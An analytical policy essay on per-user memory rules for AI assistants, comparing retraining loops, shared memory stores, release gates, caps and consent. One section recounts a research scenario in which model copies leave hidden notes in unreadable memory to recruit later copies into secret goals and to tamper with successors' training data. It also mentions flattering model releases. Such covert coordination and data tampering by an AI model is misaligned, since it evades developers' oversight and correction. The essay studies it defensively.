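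A live shared memory raises the same difficulty. If Ana's assistant writes a note there that makes Ben's assistant more useful, one AI system has improved another in the everyday sense. But if "improve" refers only to building or training more capable models, the condition does not cover the note.

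## Which purposes of a per-user memory rule does retraining defeat?

Legal definitions determine which systems a rule covers, but whether covering them does any good depends on what lawmakers want to prevent. Nobody appears to have argued in print about exactly this rule, so the three positions below are reconstructed from the work of writers who discussed something close to it.

### The case that the rule is symbolic

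The per-user memory rule doesn't restrict retraining, which can still bring Ana's lessons to Ben. On this view, the rule affects when and how Ben gets plot_line, but not whether he gets it.

Drexler gives a reason to expect that developers who can't pool lessons across users in a live store will want to do it through retraining. When N agents share one training process, each bears 1/N of its cost. Similarly, if a developer fixes the cause of an error as soon as any agent runs into it, each agent has at most a 1/N chance of being the first to hit it. With a million users, Ben would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of being the one to discover that draw_line no longer works.

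Drexler also expects AI to improve mainly through research and development, and thinks agents that modify themselves will become less useful even as they become easier to build. In a later essay, he describes AI as the product of "human-led R&D and aggregated training data". If that is right, a rule about what a running assistant may learn regulates a less important source of improvement.

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI, expects more from learning in use. He argues that models that learn on the job could combine what all their copies learn, so a single AI would in effect learn every job in the economy. He thinks it might quickly become a superintelligence for practical purposes, without further advances in algorithms. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he passes on a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge that agents would do jobs, then bring what they had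 learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches. That is close to periodic retraining, so a rule that exempts retraining might permit the process Patel considers so powerful.

Neither writer discusses a per-user rule. They support the premise that pooling is useful and can happen through training, but the conclusion that the rule is symbolic is an inference from that premise. Its weakest assumption is that lessons from conversations survive training. Research on memorization and rare facts suggests that a model usually doesn't retain a fact that only Ana mentions, whereas a live store would reproduce it for Ben word for word.

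### The case that it keeps the decision with people

A defender of the rule can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the rule provides a real check. Under it, Ana's correction can reach Ben only after a developer has chosen the data, trained a new version and released it, and the developer can refuse at any of these points. The check matters even if most corrections pass it, just as a required building inspection matters even if most buildings pass. Drexler's account also supports this view, because he counts testing before release among the advantages of central learning.

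A developer now trains a model, corrects what it dislikes, tests the result and freezes the weights, so the safety work comes last. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a last-mover advantage and argues that learning after release eliminates it. Periodic retraining restores the advantage each round, because the developer can correct and test the model after it has learned from users. The rule would keep the safety work last for everything that passes between users, but not for Ana's own notes, which change her assistant's behavior after the last test.

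People who approve a new version of a model seldom approve the individual lessons it has learned. In April 2025, OpenAI staff decided to release a version of ChatGPT that flattered people, but nobody there had decided that it should. The rule as worded doesn't require anyone to approve a release, since a developer could let a script release any version that passes its tests.

### The case that the difference is one of degree

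In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, a company called OpenBrain never finishes training its model Agent-2. From January 2027, Agent-2 gets new weights every day, trained partly on data that the previous day's version produced. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, described how the company gets there in a comment that Zvi quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. The company adds another round of fine-tuning every week, and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work.

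The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the end of such a path as a single continuous process in which a model learns while it serves users. Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* argues that if a base model changes daily, there will no longer be a distinct moment between training and deployment, and a law that depends on that moment will soon be out of date.

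These writers describe the trend, and the argument about the rule can be reconstructed in small steps. Everyone would agree that a company that updates its model once a year is retraining it. If the company keeps halving the interval, after 11 halvings it is about 4.3 hours, slightly faster than Cursor's loop. After 16 it is eight minutes, about the pace of a live store in which each task takes ten minutes. No single halving seems to turn retraining into live pooling, so the difference must be one of degree.

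But even a small step can matter if it leaves too little time for testing. If a proper set of tests takes three days, going from eight days to four leaves enough time, but going from four to two does not. Protection also depends on how carefully the company checks each version. A company that released one version a year without reading any of the data or running any tests would protect its customers less than one that released monthly after a careful review.

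A per-user memory rule would also not affect the daily updates in *AI 2027*, because they involve no customer's lessons. OpenBrain has not released Agent-2 when the updates begin, and the model learns from synthetic data, from recordings of paid workers, and from games, coding problems and research tasks.

### Capability growth that nobody approved

Some lawmakers might want the rule to stop an AI system from becoming much more capable through use without anyone's agreement. How much the rule would help depends on whether written notes can pass on skill, and Patel doubts that they can pass on much. He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, sending them away at the first mistake, and giving written advice to the next student. He argues that no set of notes would let a beginner play well at the first attempt. The blogger Zvi is less sure, because the next "student"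 can be the same model in the same state every time, with hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes or more, and it can also write programs and tools for its successors.

The experiments on shared memory give Zvi some support, since lessons stored as text helped agents even with tasks that nobody had attempted before, but they don't show how much such lessons can help. If Patel is right, the rule blocks shared notes but still allows training, which is more powerful because it changes the weights. The rule would matter more if Zvi is right that shared notes could add a lot of ability.

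Retraining weakens this purpose but doesn't defeat it. New abilities arrive in a version that staff can test and hold back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. But approval covers only the abilities that somebody measured, and there is less time to measure them as releases speed up.

The boundary between users leaves a larger gap than retraining does. Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a company run by a central AI that makes specialized copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn, whether through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to its weights. Patel says he is only 25% sure that this is roughly how such firms will work. Every copy works for the same firm, so if a law counts the firm as one user, a per-user memory rule allows the central AI to pool everything the copies learn.

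Pooling within one large customer could also achieve much of what pooling among all customers would. In his December 2025 essay, Patel expects diminishing returns: the first thousand AI consultants each learn a great deal, while the millionth probably sees little that the others missed. He suggests that the gains may follow a power law, which would look like this:

total gain = c × nᵃ

Here n is the number of copies at work, and c and a are constants that nobody has measured. If a were 0.1, a million copies would gain about twice as much as a thousand, because 1,000 to the power 0.1 is about 2. A bank or government department with a thousand agents would then get about half of the possible benefit without learning from any other customer.

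Cost may widen the gap between large and small customers. According to *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, a set of weights runs efficiently only when it serves thousands of requests at once, and running a private set for one person might be more than 100 times less efficient. Under the per-user rule, a large company could afford weights that learn from its own work, while Ana would probably have to rely on notes.

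### Errors and manipulation

Retraining does not defeat this purpose when errors are isolated. If Ana is wrong about plot_line, one bad example among millions will almost certainly not change Ben's answers.

Retraining defeats the purpose of a per-user memory rule when many conversations push the model the same way, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery and Composer's unnecessary questions. Keeping each user's memory separate would not have prevented either problem. How far retraining defeats the rule's protection against deliberately planted falsehoods depends on how many false votes it takes to change a large model.

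Drexler's point about errors also implies a drawback of the rule here, since pooling spreads corrections as well as mistakes. If 100,000 programmers use the charting library and each loses three minutes finding out that draw_line has a new name, together they lose 5,000 hours. With a shared store, most of them would lose no time once Ana's assistant had saved the correction. Under the rule, each of them has to correct their own assistant until the developer releases a model trained on the new name.

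### Users' information

"Keeping users' information apart" can mean two things. One is that Ben should never learn what Ana told her assistant. Retraining mostly preserves this separation because a model is unlikely to reproduce a detail that appeared in only one conversation, though outsiders can't verify this without the logs.

The other meaning is that nobody should use Ana's conversations for other people's benefit. Retraining defeats this purpose entirely for any conversation that enters the training set. OpenAI's training data can include remembered notes as well as chats, so even notes that the rule keeps separate for each user can help train a model that other people use.

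The second meaning matters to a mathematician who worries that a company will benefit from unpublished ideas, and to a firm that competes with its AI supplier. A per-user memory rule gives them very little protection, and an opt-out from training gives them more.

### Copies that coordinate through a common store

A popular assistant runs as a very large number of copies with the same weights. Copies in separate conversations normally can't pass messages to one another, but a shared memory store would let them. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* explains why this could be dangerous even if nearly every copy behaves well.

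In its example, a model occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but once in a while it leaves a prominent note in a memory that people can't read, encouraging later copies to act on the same concern in secret. Those copies strengthen the note, and eventually the goal becomes important enough for the model to tamper with the data used to train its successors. The process selects for such goals because wanting long-term influence gives a copy a reason to recruit later copies, which only wanting to finish a spreadsheet does not.

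Whether a note spreads depends on a simple product:

new notes per old note = later sessions that read it × share of those that write another

If 50 later sessions read each note and 1% of them write another, each note leads to half a note on average, and the idea dies out. If 4% do, the number of new notes doubles with each generation, and one note leads to about a million in the 20th. These figures are invented, but they show how a behavior too rare to show up in testing could become common. With per-user memory, only one person's sessions can read the note, so it can't spread beyond that person's assistant.

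Retraining is a poor substitute for this channel. Redwood Research notes that when a developer trains on human feedback, people decide how strongly to reinforce each behavior, and a copy has no intended way to send knowledge to later ones. The model would already have to be manipulating its training to use it as a memory, perhaps together with other copies, and even then specific ideas might not get through. Training the model directly on its past sessions so that it remembered them would provide a better channel. Retraining on users' reactions therefore leaves this purpose largely intact, even when it happens every five hours.

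This purpose is also the most speculative of the four. Redwood Research wrote in May 2025 that it had seen no clear example of such spread, and that it didn't know whether it would happen through a memory bank, shared documents or continual training.

Even without retraining, separate memories have limits. Herd, in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, points out that an ordinary new belief can in effect change an agent's goals, much as a child may stop eating meat after learning where it comes from. For example, an agent trained to be helpful and honest with people might conclude that some AI systems are people. Herd thinks it would be hard to block such beliefs without also blocking useful learning. The per-user rule would confine the new belief to one user's assistant. But all the copies share the same weights, so thousands of them could reach the same conclusion from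 similar evidence without communicating.

Under the rule, the copies that serve one customer could still share a memory. *AI 2027* describes a scenario with memory banks shared by all the agents that work for a person, for a company or in a type of job such as programming. If a company counts as one user, the rule would forbid only the banks shared across a type of job.

### Two hard cases

The per-user rule is easiest to apply to a model that changes every few months and to a live store that nobody checks. Two other arrangements are harder to classify.

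One is a slower version of the weekly review described earlier, in which people review and release a shared memory once a month. If the review takes a week, a note takes 22 days on average to reach other users.

The other is a loop like Cursor's, which could retrain a model every five hours on data nobody has read. Each checkpoint goes through automatic tests, and engineers watch for problems after its release.

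The table shows what would remain of each purpose if the law allowed each system. It assumes that the unreviewed store is open to every user's assistant, with no filters or access rules.

| | Retraining every two months | Five-hour loop, data unread | Shared store, monthly review | Shared store, no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a lesson spreads | Staff, for a whole version | Staff or a script, from test scores | Reviewers, note by note | Nobody |
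| Typical delay | Months | Hours | About three weeks | Minutes |
| Preventing unapproved capability growth | Weakened | Mostly defeated | Mostly intact | Defeated |
| Stopping errors and manipulation | Weakened | Weakened further | Mostly intact | Defeated |
| Keeping information from other users | Mostly intact | Mostly intact | Weakened | Defeated |
| Preventing coordination between copies | Mostly intact | Mostly intact | Weakened | Defeated |
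| Under the rule as worded | Allowed | Probably allowed | Disputed | Forbidden |

The reviewed store does better than the retraining loop on capability growth and errors. A reviewer can reject a single note in the store but has to accept or reject a checkpoint as a whole. The store also stays the same for a month, which leaves time to find out how it has changed the model's abilities.

The loop serves the other two purposes better than a store does. A store keeps people's exact words, including Ana's folder name if the reviewers miss it, while a model trained on people's reactions is much less likely to repeat their words. A store also carries messages from one copy to another, even if they arrive only at the end of the month. Redwood Research recommends keeping memories in readable text but warns that a model could easily hide a message in innocent-looking text. It also suggests tracking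 how often copies refer to each memory, which might reveal a note that spreads unusually fast.

The four systems therefore can't be ranked by safety according to their speed or whether they use text or weights. A rule that accepts all retraining will permit the five-hour loop, and one that treats every shared store as pooling will forbid the monthly system, even though it is the only one of the four in which a person considers whether each lesson should apply to everyone.

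Testing also works differently in the two hard cases. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, argues that a test at release misses how a system develops afterwards, whether through memory features or changes to its weights. The paper proposes letting the system learn in a closed environment first, to see which kinds of behavior it can reach, and then forecasting its development once people use it. Redwood Research points out that testers can build an artificial memory as large as the real one but may not be able to recreate the long chain of sessions that determined which notes survived. Monthly review makes this easier because the chain grows for only a month before somebody inspects it. In the same month, the five-hour loop produces 144 versions, each trained on reactions to the one before.

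### A minimum interval or a release gate

A lawmaker who doubts that the boundary between users is the right one could regulate the spread of lessons in other ways.

A minimum interval would be the easiest rule to check. The law might let lessons from users reach other users at most once every 30 days, whether through weights or a store. That would end the five-hour loop but allow the store that is updated monthly. Patel prefers monthly or quarterly inspections of the company to a check before each release. His version is much looser, because a five-hour loop could run about 440 times between quarterly inspections.

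An interval would delay good lessons as well as bad ones, so the law would need exceptions for security fixes and for restoring an older version. Companies would also resist it. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about four months before releasing it in June 2026, and argues that once models learn mainly from use, a gap like that would give competitors four months of extra learning. One loophole is that an interval limits how often a model changes but not how much. A company could also keep 12 versions, update each one every 30 days on a different date, and send its users to the newest, so they would get a changed model every two and a half days.

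A release gate would require a named person to approve the changed system, based on specified tests, before a lesson from one user reaches others. This comes closest to what defenders of the per-user rule say they want, and it would apply to both memory stores and model weights. It takes staff time, especially for fast update loops, since a five-hour cycle needs nearly five approvals a day.

The loophole is that, at that rate, the person is likely to approve any version that passes the tests. The tests that Jackson and colleagues describe already serve as a kind of gate in Composer's loop, but both of Composer's bad habits evidently got past whatever checks were in place. A stricter law could require the approver to read a sample of the data and to compare the new version with one from a month earlier, which would reveal gradual changes. This would in effect also set a minimum interval between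 versions, because reading takes time.

### Records, caps and consent

The law could require a provenance record for models as well as stores. A model's record would list the conversations used in training, but not what the model learned from each. Even that record would have helped in the Navier–Stokes dispute.

Such a record reduces privacy because it restores the link between people and their conversations that developers remove before training. Someone who stole it would learn who had said what. The record is also easy to get around. If a contractor reads Ana's chat and writes a fresh example that uses plot_line, the record may list the contractor as the source rather than Ana. A record also doesn't stop a lesson from spreading. In tests by Hu and colleagues, agents sometimes misused other people's preferences even when labels named the owner.

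A cap on one user's influence would prevent some of the harm directly. Differential privacy can provide a cap for weights, though it reduces quality somewhat. The law could set one for a store by requiring that a lesson come from, say, 20 separate users before anyone else's assistant may read it. That would keep out most private facts and most lone attackers, but it would also slow down the rarest lessons, which may be the most useful. If 100 people a day run into the draw_line error, the correction qualifies in about five hours, but at one person a week it takes about 20 weeks.

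People could use fake accounts to get around a per-user cap, and checking identities would reduce privacy. The law would also have to say whether a company with 10,000 agents counts as one user or 10,000. Even a perfect cap would not prevent a fault that most users encourage, such as flattery, because each person contributes only a little to it.

With opt-in consent, only people who had agreed would contribute to what others receive. Hu and colleagues recommend consent for any real deployment of shared memory. Consent would deal with the complaint that companies use people's conversations for others' benefit, which the per-user rule does little to address. The main drawback is that there would be less data, and the people who agree may not be typical. If few programmers who use the charting library agree, the model may keep writing draw_line for longer.

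*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* expects AI laboratories to subsidize users who let a model train on their sessions, and perhaps to deny their best models to businesses that refuse. Unless the law also banned such terms, consent given under them would be legal but not very free. Ana's consent also doesn't protect Ben, who receives the lessons whether or not he agreed to anything. Requiring consent would also do little to limit capability growth. With the invented exponent of 0.1 used earlier, a company that learned from only 5% of a million copies would still get about 74% of the gain.

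Of these five alternatives, only a release gate would do much to stop copies from coordinating through a common store, and only if reviewers could recognize a hidden message. Separate memories prevent this more reliably, but each user doesn't need a separate one. Redwood Research suggests keeping several independent memory banks, deleting memories from time to time, and having a copy without access to the memories monitor the others. If a service divided its users at random among 100 stores, Ana's correction could help 1% of them immediately, and a harmful note in the same store would reach no more than that 1% unless a person or a later round of training spread it further.
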